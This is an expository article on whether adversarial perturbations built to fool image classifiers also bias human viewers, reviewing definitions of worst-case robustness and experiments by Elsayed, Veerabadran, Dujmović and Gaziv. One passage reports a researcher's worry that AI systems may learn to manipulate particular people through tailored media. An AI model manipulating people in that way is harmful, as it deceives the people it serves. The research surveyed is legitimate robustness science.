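# Human susceptibility to adversarial inputs and what it implies about intelligence and robustness

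## What worst-case robustness means, and how it applies to people

An adversarial input is an input that someone chooses in order to make a computer program or a person err. Examples include a photograph that an optimisation program has altered to mislead an image classifier, a drawing that makes two equal lines look unequal, a forged invoice and a con artist's story. Computer scientists have studied adversarial inputs to machines since at least 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how spammers get past filters trained to catch them. Researchers on neural networks began to pay attention about a decade later, after Christian Szegedy's group showed that changes too small to see could make a trained network err. Battista Biggio's group published similar attacks in 2013. People have deceived one another for much longer, but researchers came late to studying human deception in the same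 terms. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the pictures that fool machines also affect people, which nobody had thoroughly tested before.

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which a classifier labels correctly. An attacker adds a pattern too faint for an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour to store, and the classifier then labels the photograph "gibbon". A person comparing the two pictures notices no difference.

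People therefore seem to show that a mind can be both capable and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe this as a common assumption in their field. Elsayed and colleagues reason that if the brain resists a class of attacks, then a mechanism for resisting them exists, and engineers can hope to copy it. If the brain does not resist them, security researchers should perhaps stop trying to make each model robust and instead build systems that stay secure even when they contain fragile models.

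The inference from people has a gap. Whoever altered the panda computed the change from the inner workings of one network, so people's resistance to it shows only that a change made to fool that network does not fool people. A fair comparison needs a change computed against a human visual system, but the strongest attacks depend on detailed knowledge of the target, which neuroscientists do not yet have for a brain. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the primate visual system, the supposed "gold standard" of robust perception. Trying changes at random is a poor substitute because an image can change in so many directions that an experimenter with a few hours of recording time will almost certainly miss the damaging ones.

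Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The second claim is weaker and does not imply the first. It also needs a qualification, since Elsayed and colleagues found that such changes can sway people who see a picture for a fraction of a second. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) raises the possibility that some of the apparent gap between people and machines comes from the way experimenters compare them.

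### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case performance is how often a person or system is right on inputs drawn from ordinary experience. Let *x* be an input, *y* the right answer to it, *f*(*x*) the answer the system gives, and *D* the distribution of ordinary cases, that is, how often each case turns up. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average-case error is then the expected loss:

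$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

For the worst case, an attacker may add a perturbation δ to each input before the system answers, as long as the size of δ does not exceed a limit ε. Tsipras and colleagues write the resulting quantity as an expected maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Because of the maximum, the term in brackets equals 1 if any permitted perturbation produces an error, even if all the others are harmless. Worst-case robustness means staying correct on every input an attacker is allowed to choose, so a robust system keeps the second quantity, worst-case error, low. Since the attacker can also leave the input unchanged, worst-case error is never lower than average-case error.

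The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on the system. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network named Swin-L correctly labels 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and 62.3% when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Swin-L is adversarially trained, which means its developers attacked it throughout training and trained it on the attacked images so that small perturbations would change its answers less often. Networks without such training do far worse under attack.

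The gap between average and worst-case performance can be almost total. Suppose that a system errs on exactly one input in a million. A user who sends it a thousand ordinary inputs has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the error, and a tester who tries ten thousand will very probably record a perfect score. But someone who knows the bad input can send it every time and get an error every time. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls this a "test set attack", in which the attacker looks for one mistake and then repeats it. The same system has an error rate of 0.0001% for the user and 100% for the attacker, because they choose their inputs differently.

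An attack then depends on finding an input that works. Guessing at random takes a million tries on average, or under twelve days with a program that answers once a second. A person who took ten seconds per answer would need almost a year of eight-hour days, and would become suspicious long before the end.

The second formula still averages over starting inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a stricter measure, worst-case risk, as the highest loss on any input that can occur. The one-in-a-million system fails under that standard. Nobody can search every possible picture, so researchers search near known pictures and treat the result as a stand-in for the worst case.

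### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The subscript *p* in the formula specifies the norm, which is the way of measuring a change's size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The choice of norm affects which changes count as large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which researchers usually put on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 4/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L∞ size of 1 but an L2 size of only 1.73. The single-pixel change is therefore about sixty times larger than the faint overall shift by the L∞ norm, but smaller by the L2 norm.

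The budget exists so that researchers can use the original picture's right answer for the altered one without relabeling it. With a large enough budget, the attacker could paste in a different picture, and a new answer would be correct. Many people assume the budget is meant to keep the change invisible, which Goodfellow calls a misconception.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, whereas in an untargeted attack any error will do. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition needs the system to mistake him for someone with permission to enter, not just for anyone else.

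*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) specifies what a human equivalent of the panda would be. If people were as vulnerable as standard networks, then for any clear photograph, say of bananas, and any other category, say crocodile, some change of at most 1% of the scale in each pixel value would make a viewer answer "crocodile". The viewer would look straight at the picture for at least a tenth to a fifth of a second and make a forced choice, picking one answer from a list. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no such change exists, because people recognise objects largely by shape and a tiny perturbation cannot alter a shape much. They concede that the answer is, strictly speaking, unknown. A person could also pass this test and still err when given larger pixel changes, a shorter glimpse or a choice between two similar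 animals.

Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they may change. A white-box attacker knows all of a system's parameters and can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value pushes the system towards an error. The standard procedure moves every value a small step in the damaging direction, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this procedure for both attack and training. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that nobody can obtain a gradient from a human brain, and that people's answers vary from trial to trial and depend on what they saw before.

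An attacker who can't see a system's inner workings can use a transfer attack, which means building the attack on a different system, called a surrogate model, and then trying it on the target. This works because, as Goodfellow reports, inputs that fool one model often fool others, even models of quite different design. Attackers improve their odds by fooling several surrogates at once, or by training a surrogate to copy the target's answers. When the target is a human viewer, the surrogate has to be a neural network that resembles human vision closely enough. A successful attack is then good evidence that people are susceptible, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that they are robust, because transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Uesato and colleagues also warn that resistance to one transfer attack need not mean resistance in general.

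Who moves first also matters. According to Goodfellow, a defender who has seen the attack can train on it and usually wins, while an attacker who can study a finished defence is extremely hard to stop. People face both situations. They have a chance to prepare for a scam that newspapers have described in detail, but not for a new one.

### When a person counts as mistaken

Researchers who test classifiers mostly take human labels as the right answers. This works well enough for classifiers but not for people, who could never be fooled if their own judgement defined the right answer. A formal definition can have this effect unintentionally. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) measures a classifier against a reference classifier and does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the reference classifier's own answer. If the reference is a human viewer, the viewer's answers can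 never count as errors.

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", insists on a standard outside human opinion for this reason. He requires only that the attacker intend to cause a mistake, not that the attack succeed, so that it makes sense to talk about an error rate on adversarial inputs. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of prime numbers, which people in a hurry guess badly but which can be checked with arithmetic. Altered photographs are harder to judge because they no longer show a real scene to check them against. The definition also can't require that the change be imperceptible, because if a change makes a person see a dog instead of a cat, the person has perceived it.

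Three yardsticks get round the difficulty, each for a different sort of deception.

For altered photographs, the standard for a correct label is the judgement of a viewer with unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues kept their perturbations small enough that such a viewer would still give the original label, so they could count a different label from a hurried viewer as a mistake. If a picture misled the unhurried viewer too, this standard couldn't identify the error, because the picture would count as having changed category. They acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people with no time limit will need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

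For illusions of length, brightness or colour, a physical measurement can establish whether the viewer is wrong. A ruler can show that two lines are equal, whatever the viewer reports, even after looking for a long time, but no instrument measures whether a picture is of a cat. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that illusions commonly involve a discrepancy between perception and "reality", but refuse to call them adversarial examples, because an illusion needs its own special figure, while an attacker can perturb any photograph. This is a sound objection to the claim that illusions show people to be as fragile as networks. The viewer is still wrong about the lines, however, and Goodfellow's broader definition includes figures drawn to mislead the eye, because it does not require a small change to an existing picture.

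Fraud needs a different yardstick for error. In social engineering, an attacker gets access, money or action by deceiving a person rather than by breaking a technical system. Often there is nothing to measure and no picture to look at for longer, so the yardstick is whether the victim, on learning the facts, agrees that the payment or disclosure was a mistake. This is the least exact of the yardsticks. It will tend to undercount errors, because some victims never learn the facts and some are too proud to admit the mistake. It can also overcount them, when someone regrets a decision that was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

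### Existence, discovery and harm

The claim that people can be fooled may mean that people make errors, that an attacker can find those errors, or that the errors do harm. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

A model can have errors that no attacker finds. Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the difference between a model's true worst-case error and the error that a particular attacker produces. This difference can be large. One published defence kept 75% accuracy under the attack its designers had used, but 0% under a better search. Salvatore and colleagues note that any measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower. Where their assumptions hold, the mathematical proofs show that errors must exist, but not how hard they are to find. That difficulty can be a real protection. Mądry and colleagues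 compare their limits on the attacker with those in cryptography, where a system has to withstand only attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. Some of people's apparent robustness may come from this kind of obscurity, since a brain is hard to inspect and a person won't take part in a million trials.

The harm an adversarial input does depends on what follows from the wrong answer. A participant who calls a cat a dog in a laboratory loses nothing, but a clerk who pays a forged invoice has lost the money, however ordinary the trick was. Goodfellow says that contests over small perturbations are tools for basic research and not models of real security problems, because attackers outside the laboratory seldom have to limit how much they change an input. A con artist has no such limit and can use anything the target might hear, read or see and still believe, which is a far larger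 set of inputs than the pictures within 4/255 of a photograph.

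## Altered images that bias human viewers

In a 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool neural networks and then showed the pictures to people. People who saw an altered picture of a cat for a fraction of a second were more likely to call it a dog. Later experiments used much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. People's answers were still biased in the same direction, but very weakly.

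### Pictures seen for 63 milliseconds

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues sorted them into three pairs of categories: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. For each photograph, a program searched for a perturbation that would make networks give the other label in the pair.

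To improve the odds that the images would also fool people, the program attacked ten networks together. It tried to raise the probability that the group as a whole gave to the wrong label:

$$P_{\text{group}}(y\mid X)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{10}P_k(y\mid X)\Big)^{1/10}$$

Here $P_k(y\mid X)$ is the probability that network *k* gives to label *y* for picture *X*, and the right-hand side is the geometric mean of the ten probabilities. A geometric mean falls towards zero if any term does, so fooling nine networks raised it little if the tenth still gave nearly all its probability to the correct label. Elsayed and colleagues then kept only the images that fooled all ten.

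The researchers also added a layer in front of the networks that blurred each picture increasingly towards its edges, as the retina does. A person sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network normally receives the whole picture equally sharp. Without the blur, the program could have put its changes into fine detail at the edges, where viewers would have missed them. The researchers calculated the blur from measurements of the macaque visual system, the size of the picture and the viewer's distance from the screen.

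The perturbation budget was ε = 32 on a scale of 255, eight times the budget in the Swin-L test described earlier. People could see that the pictures had been altered. The images also fooled two networks that the program had not attacked between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the category and condition. One of these networks was adversarially trained.

Thirty-eight people looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten random high-contrast patterns in quick succession. These patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the picture. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small change in accuracy easier to measure. The short glimpse also leaves the brain little time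 to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the ten networks lacked.

To test whether altered pictures cause mistakes simply because their quality is worse, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation adds as much noise, but its pixel changes no longer line up with the animal's edges and markings. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of the two unattacked networks on at most 1.5% of pictures. If noise alone misled people, they would err as often on the flipped versions as on the adversarial ones.

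A perturbation that lines up with the picture could still cause errors just by covering the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. To test for this, Elsayed and colleagues used a second control, the "false" condition, in which neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Covering parts of the aeroplane would give the participant no reason to prefer "dog". Half of these pictures targeted each answer, so a participant's general preference for one button would cancel out. The perturbation budget was slightly larger in this condition, at ε = 40.

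In the false condition, participants chose the program's target answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. This bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. The bias was statistically reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. When the right answer was available, most participants did worse on the adversarial images than on the flipped ones: 22 of 35 with dogs and cats, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbages. The difference in average accuracy was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

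Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe this experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, as the first of five. They state that it is the 2018 experiment, with the same 38 participants, so it does not count as a replication. They add the size of the effect, reporting that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on adversarial images than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The ten networks, by design, got every adversarial image wrong.

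### What unlimited time changes

People with no time limit generally gave the right answer. In 2018 the evidence was informal. Elsayed and colleagues invited readers to look at the printed pictures, and an email survey asked 13 people about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often called a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later formally tested 50 people, who could study the altered pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they wished. They mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

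Most answers were therefore right, but a gap of 4.6 points remained. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that perturbations of this size may hide some useful detail, which may explain part of the original effect. That part could be substantial, since 4.6 points is within the range they give for hurried viewers, although the two tests used different people and settings. Hidden detail can't explain the result in the false condition, so that condition is better evidence that the perturbations pushed people towards a particular answer.

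Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why time helps. The brain's feedback connections may correct the error, or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that an attack on networks without feedback would not find. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations and does not show which features of the perturbations misled people. The researchers noticed that the program tended to break up or strengthen the edges of objects, alter textures and make changes in dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see, but they did not test these observations.

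### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

A theorem about errors in noise suggests that people must have adversarial errors, but networks might not share any of them. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about how much the errors overlap. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected images from published attacks whose designers had not considered human vision. Many were abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that AlexNet, an influential early network, classified as a bagel. Others were handwritten digits, photographs with an altered corner, and computer models of objects with a strange texture.

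In most of the eight experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given each image. In one, they instead said what the image was, choosing from 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, which was never below 81%.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this rule 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. They recomputed the results as the average share of images on which a participant gave the network's answer:

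| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: guess the network's label out of 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
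| Patterns like television static: match one of 8 to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: any digit except the original | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Participants' agreement with the network was low, at 10%, but that is nearly five times what guessing would give. None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images. The appendix to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives image-by-image results for the "What is this?" experiment. Most participants gave the same label as the network for only one image, which was labelled a chain-link fence and looked like one.

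Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. An orange curve, for example, could be a volcano if the other options are a bagel and a keyboard. They showed 200 new participants ten of the abstract patterns, with four labels to choose from for each. When the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the original list, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some obvious feature with the image, such as "table lamp" and "missile" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from a thousand options, which included these similar wrong labels.

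The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Each label had five published patterns, which the network classified with equal confidence. Participants who saw the most convincing pattern for each label agreed with the network well above chance, and those who saw the least convincing agreed below chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own patterns of coloured static to fool two networks, but found no agreement on these, either on average or for any single image.

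They then collected 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. Images that fool many networks should fool people more often if networks and people see in similar ways. Two networks picked at random agreed on over 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the wrong labels were tempting. The researchers had chosen those tempting labels using names that other people had suggested for each image, so people were likely to choose them. The low agreement therefore shows that people saw something else in these patterns, but not that they get nothing from the features that networks use.

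Zhou and Firestone had anticipated some of this. They doubted that their participants recognised the objects in any ordinary sense, and compared the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but that no one would mistake for one. A network cannot indicate that difference, because it must output a label from its list. They also thought that no one would see a gibbon in the altered panda, even when forced to choose, because the human eye may be too coarse to detect the change.

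So most participants in these experiments were not fooled. They were asked to predict someone else's mistake, and those looking at altered digits could not give the original digit as an answer. The experiments do show that people can sometimes see what a network has responded to. Dujmović and colleagues think the same kind of superficial feature explains the 2018 result. They accept that effect as real but small, with accuracy falling by less than 10% from its level on unaltered photographs.

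### Nearly identical pictures with no time limit

The strange patterns did not show whether people respond to changes as small as those that fool networks. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare images instead of labelling them. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The images stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its obvious content could not favour either one.

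The researchers used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They attacked six networks together. During the search, the program rotated, resized and shifted the pictures so that the effect would not depend on each participant's screen or seating position. About 390 people took part online in each of Experiments 2 to 4. Each completed 96 ordinary trials and 8 checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered picture of a dog beside one of a cat. The researchers excluded people who failed the checks.

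The three experiments differ in what the second picture was, and each deals with a weakness of another.

In Experiment 2, both pictures came from the same photograph, such as one of a cat. The program had altered one to raise networks' confidence that it showed a cat and the other to lower it. People picked the first version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four budgets. The question makes sense to anyone, but people may have chosen the first version only because it was sharper, if the attack sharpened that cat and blurred the other.

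In Experiment 3, Veerabadran and colleagues took a photograph of something other than a cat and perturbed one version towards "cat". The other version had the same perturbation, flipped from left to right, so the two changes were equal in size and in every other overall statistic. The bias was 5 to 7 points. A perturbation can still be easier to notice when it lines up with the picture, so people might have picked whichever version looked more distorted. The unflipped versions did look more distorted in a follow-up experiment, but the researchers found that distortion did not account for the choices in Experiment 3.

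In Experiment 4, the program pushed one version of each picture towards a cat and the other towards a truck. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted version would pick the same one for both questions and score exactly 50%. The bias was again 5 to 7 points, so people's choices depended on the question. One drawback is that it makes little sense to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but confusion about the question would pull the results towards 50%, so it cannot have created the bias.

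Experiment 4 is therefore the most convincing of the three. The bias appeared for all four pairs of categories and grew as larger perturbations were allowed. It did not come from a few unusual images, and people were no more sensitive to the most conspicuous perturbations than to the others. Even at ε = 2, which changes each pixel value by less than 1% of the scale, people chose the picture that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. A neural network given the same choice did so on 85.3%, although the attackers had no access to that network either.

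Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which moves their answers towards 50%. People also learn from a much richer world than a set of photographs, use their eyes for many tasks besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections throughout the visual cortex. Other researchers have made networks more robust by giving them something similar, which makes each reason plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in people.

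In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that imitating the retina was important for transfer to people. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the retina-like blurring layer but could not detect a reliably strong increase in bias from it. Elsayed and colleagues had also guessed, correctly, that a smaller ε would work.

### Which networks predict people best

The 2018 attack used convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture and build up from local detail. Engineers based this design loosely on the visual cortex. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them from the start. Their design comes from language processing and is not based on the anatomy of the eye or brain. If people share errors with networks because their structures are similar, attacks on convolutional networks should work better on people than attacks on self-attention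 networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues built one attack on convolutional networks and one on self-attention networks, using networks with the same training data and almost the same accuracy. In a version of Experiment 4, people followed the convolutional attack on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention attack on 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw one picture from each attack at ε = 16, both altered towards the same category, and picked the one that looked more like that category. They preferred the self-attention picture by 10 to 13 percentage points.

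The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture, and their perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. People tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). This fits Wichmann and Geirhos's view that people recognise objects largely by shape. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks overlap because both have picked up the same subtle statistical regularities of natural images, not because the networks are built like a brain. No experiment identified these regularities, so that explanation is an inference. There is direct evidence that brain-like design isn't the reason, because the self-attention networks are less brain-like and predicted people's choices at least as well.

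### How much a two-point bias amounts to

If the perturbation determines some of the choices and people guess on the rest, a result of 52% means that it determines 4% of the choices, not that 2% of people were fooled. The other 96% are guesses, and half of those go the predicted way by chance. By the same arithmetic, the perturbation determines about 71% of the network's choices.

The bias is too small to detect in any one person. An experimenter would need about 2,500 trials at that budget to show that a single participant picks the predicted picture 52% of the time rather than 50%, and each participant did 96 trials across all four budgets. The effect is reliable only when data from hundreds of people are pooled. Participants did not notice the bias either. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that they typically felt their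 choice was arbitrary.

The result is good evidence that human vision responds in the direction the attacker wanted, even to changes computed without any data from a human viewer. This contradicts the view that such changes are meaningless noise to people. For the question of whether attackers can find human weaknesses, the existence of the effect matters more than its size, because the attackers in these experiments knew nothing about the people they were testing.

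The answers in Experiment 4 are not evidence that people made a mistake. Neither picture of an omelette was a cat, so neither measurement nor a longer look could show an answer to be wrong. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single images and asked what they were, people made few errors even at ε = 16. The clear rise in wrong labels when the right one was available came in the 2018 experiment, which used larger perturbations. Even then, people with unlimited time labelled most of the cats and dogs correctly, and the perturbations may have caused their extra errors by hiding detail. These results fall far short of Wichmann and Geirhos's test, which requires a viewer to look properly at a banana and call it a crocodile.

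There is even less evidence that such images could cause harm. Both papers suggest that an altered photograph could make a politician seem more or less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues add that a weak effect could matter if someone automated it on a large scale. But they tested neither trust nor any real decision, and they designed the task to remove every other reason for choosing, while a voter has many. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both papers, is more worried in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He treats the bias, which he puts at 2 to 3% for ε = 2, as a warning that AI systems may learn to manipulate particular people with video, sound and text. He also asked his audience to vote on a pair of pictures, and by his estimate about 50% more hands went up for the predicted one. That would be a 60–40 split, a much larger effect than the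 experiment found, but he used only one pair and people could see each other's hands.

A surrogate closer to human vision could also produce an effect larger than two points. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) gives some reason to expect this. The experimenters fitted images to the responses of monkey neurons, and more than half the time these images changed how people sorted pictures into categories such as human and monkey faces. Images tailored to ordinary networks were generally ineffective in the same task. Only four or five people judged each image, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the changes were not subtle, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 52%. Adversarially trained networks, which need no brain recordings, have since produced larger effects in people as well.

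## Altered images that change what people see

The experiments that biased people's choices by a few percentage points mostly used ordinary networks as surrogates. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead used adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network). Their altered photographs changed most people's answers, with a comparable limit on the size of the alterations.

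### Nine kinds of animal, seen for 200 milliseconds

The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph, a program computed one perturbation to make a network give any wrong answer, and eight more that each aimed at a particular wrong answer. The program followed the gradient of a guide network. The researchers compared four guides, all with the convolutional design ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against attacks with an L2 size of up to 1, 3 or 10.

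The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine labelled buttons in random positions. People had no time limit for choosing a button. Since online participants sometimes answer without looking, the researchers mixed in blue circles and triangles, used them to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

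The network trained at level 3 was the best guide. When the program used it with an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. In the targeted version, people chose the program's target 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The perturbations could have caused many of the mismatches by hiding detail, but hidden detail can't explain the preference for the target, just as it couldn't in the 2018 "false" condition. With the same budget, perturbations from the ordinary network changed few answers and pushed none towards the target. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, up to the same budget, did no better than leaving the picture unchanged.

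The choice of starting picture made little difference. The success rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from other sources and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. It rose to 70% when the program started from random noise, although for some animals the results often looked unconvincing. The program could also target two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and people could often recognise both in the resulting picture.

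People were still harder to influence than networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested the pictures on a second network with the same design and training as the guide but a different random start. People needed about twice as much perturbation as this network to change their answers as often. That comparison may overstate how much more robust people are, because an attack on the guide should transfer more easily to such a similar network than to a person. An attack computed against people might need a much smaller perturbation, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds on human sensitivity.

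### Why adversarially trained networks are better guides

An ordinary network learns any pattern that helps it sort its training photographs, including faint textures that people ignore. A program that searches for the smallest change that will alter the network's answer usually changes those textures, and people's answers stay the same. Adversarial training makes such patterns useless, because the attacker can reverse them within the limit on how much an image may be changed. The network has to rely on features that a small change cannot reverse, such as the outline of a head. To alter this network's answer, the program has to change those features, which people also use.

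This account is partly an inference, but experiments on the visual neurons of monkeys support it. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. The two networks predicted neurons' responses to natural photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to design pictures meant to raise a neuron's activity in set steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The pictures from the adversarially trained network changed the neurons' activity much as predicted, and the two networks differed greatly in how well they controlled it. A related conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), describes the pictures from adversarially trained networks as more "shape-like" and the others as more "texture-like".

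Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more networks in *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*. Reznik and colleagues cite it as showing that adversarially trained networks control neurons better than other networks. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises three findings from the Prince and Wang paper. A network that predicts neurons well may still fail to control them. Networks that fail tend to make very fine-grained changes, to which neurons respond weakly. Some networks that cannot produce effective pictures can still predict which pictures from another network will work.

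A network that predicts how a neuron responds to natural pictures can still fail as a guide for altering pictures to control that neuron, because an alteration can separate features that occur together in nature. Fur usually comes with the outline of an animal, so a network that responds only to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to outlines. But a program that is free to change any pixel can add fur without the outline, which activates the network but not the neuron.

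More adversarial training did not always make a network a better guide for altering images. The network trained at level 3 was much more effective on people than the one trained at level 1, but the one trained at level 10 was somewhat less effective than the level 3 network for a given budget. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo show that adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate for people, but they do not claim that human vision became robust through anything like it.

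### How large the change was

Each picture consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible L2 distance between two pictures is √150,528, or about 388. If the program spread a budget of 30 evenly, every value would change by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.077,$$

which is about 20 levels on the usual scale of 255. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels in 2018, and Veerabadran and colleagues allowed up to 16. The budget in the new experiment was therefore not unusually large, and the ordinary guide achieved little with the same amount. Most of the difference must come from the choice of guide.

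But an L2 budget can be spread unevenly. A program could use all of it to change 10,000 values by 0.3 each, since √10,000 × 0.3 = 30. That would change every value in a square of about 58 by 58 pixels by 77 levels. The square would cover roughly 7% of the picture, easily enough room for an eye or a claw.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo chose 30 as the upper end of the range in which random changes do not affect people's answers. They report that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of that distance. Guo and colleagues favor a lower limit. Citing work by Florian Tramèr's group, they argue that above an L2 size of about 20 an attacker can change people's answers by pasting in a target object, without any model of the viewer. Blending in a faint copy of a whole photograph fails at a budget of 30, but this does not refute their argument,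 because such a copy is much harder to see than a small object at full contrast.

### A fooled viewer or a different picture

If an artist paints over a photograph of a dog until it shows a crab, someone who then says "crab" has not made a mistake. The same may be true when a program alters the photograph.

Researchers who study attacks on machines often rule out such pictures by definition. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require that people's most common label for the altered picture be the same as for the original. Their definition covers attacks with no limit on pixel changes, but the requirement would suit limited attacks equally well. A picture that 90% of people relabel would not count as an adversarial example. This makes sense for testing a network, because a network that gives the same label as nearly everyone has not obviously failed. But any definition that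 takes human labels as the right answers excludes attacks that fool most people.

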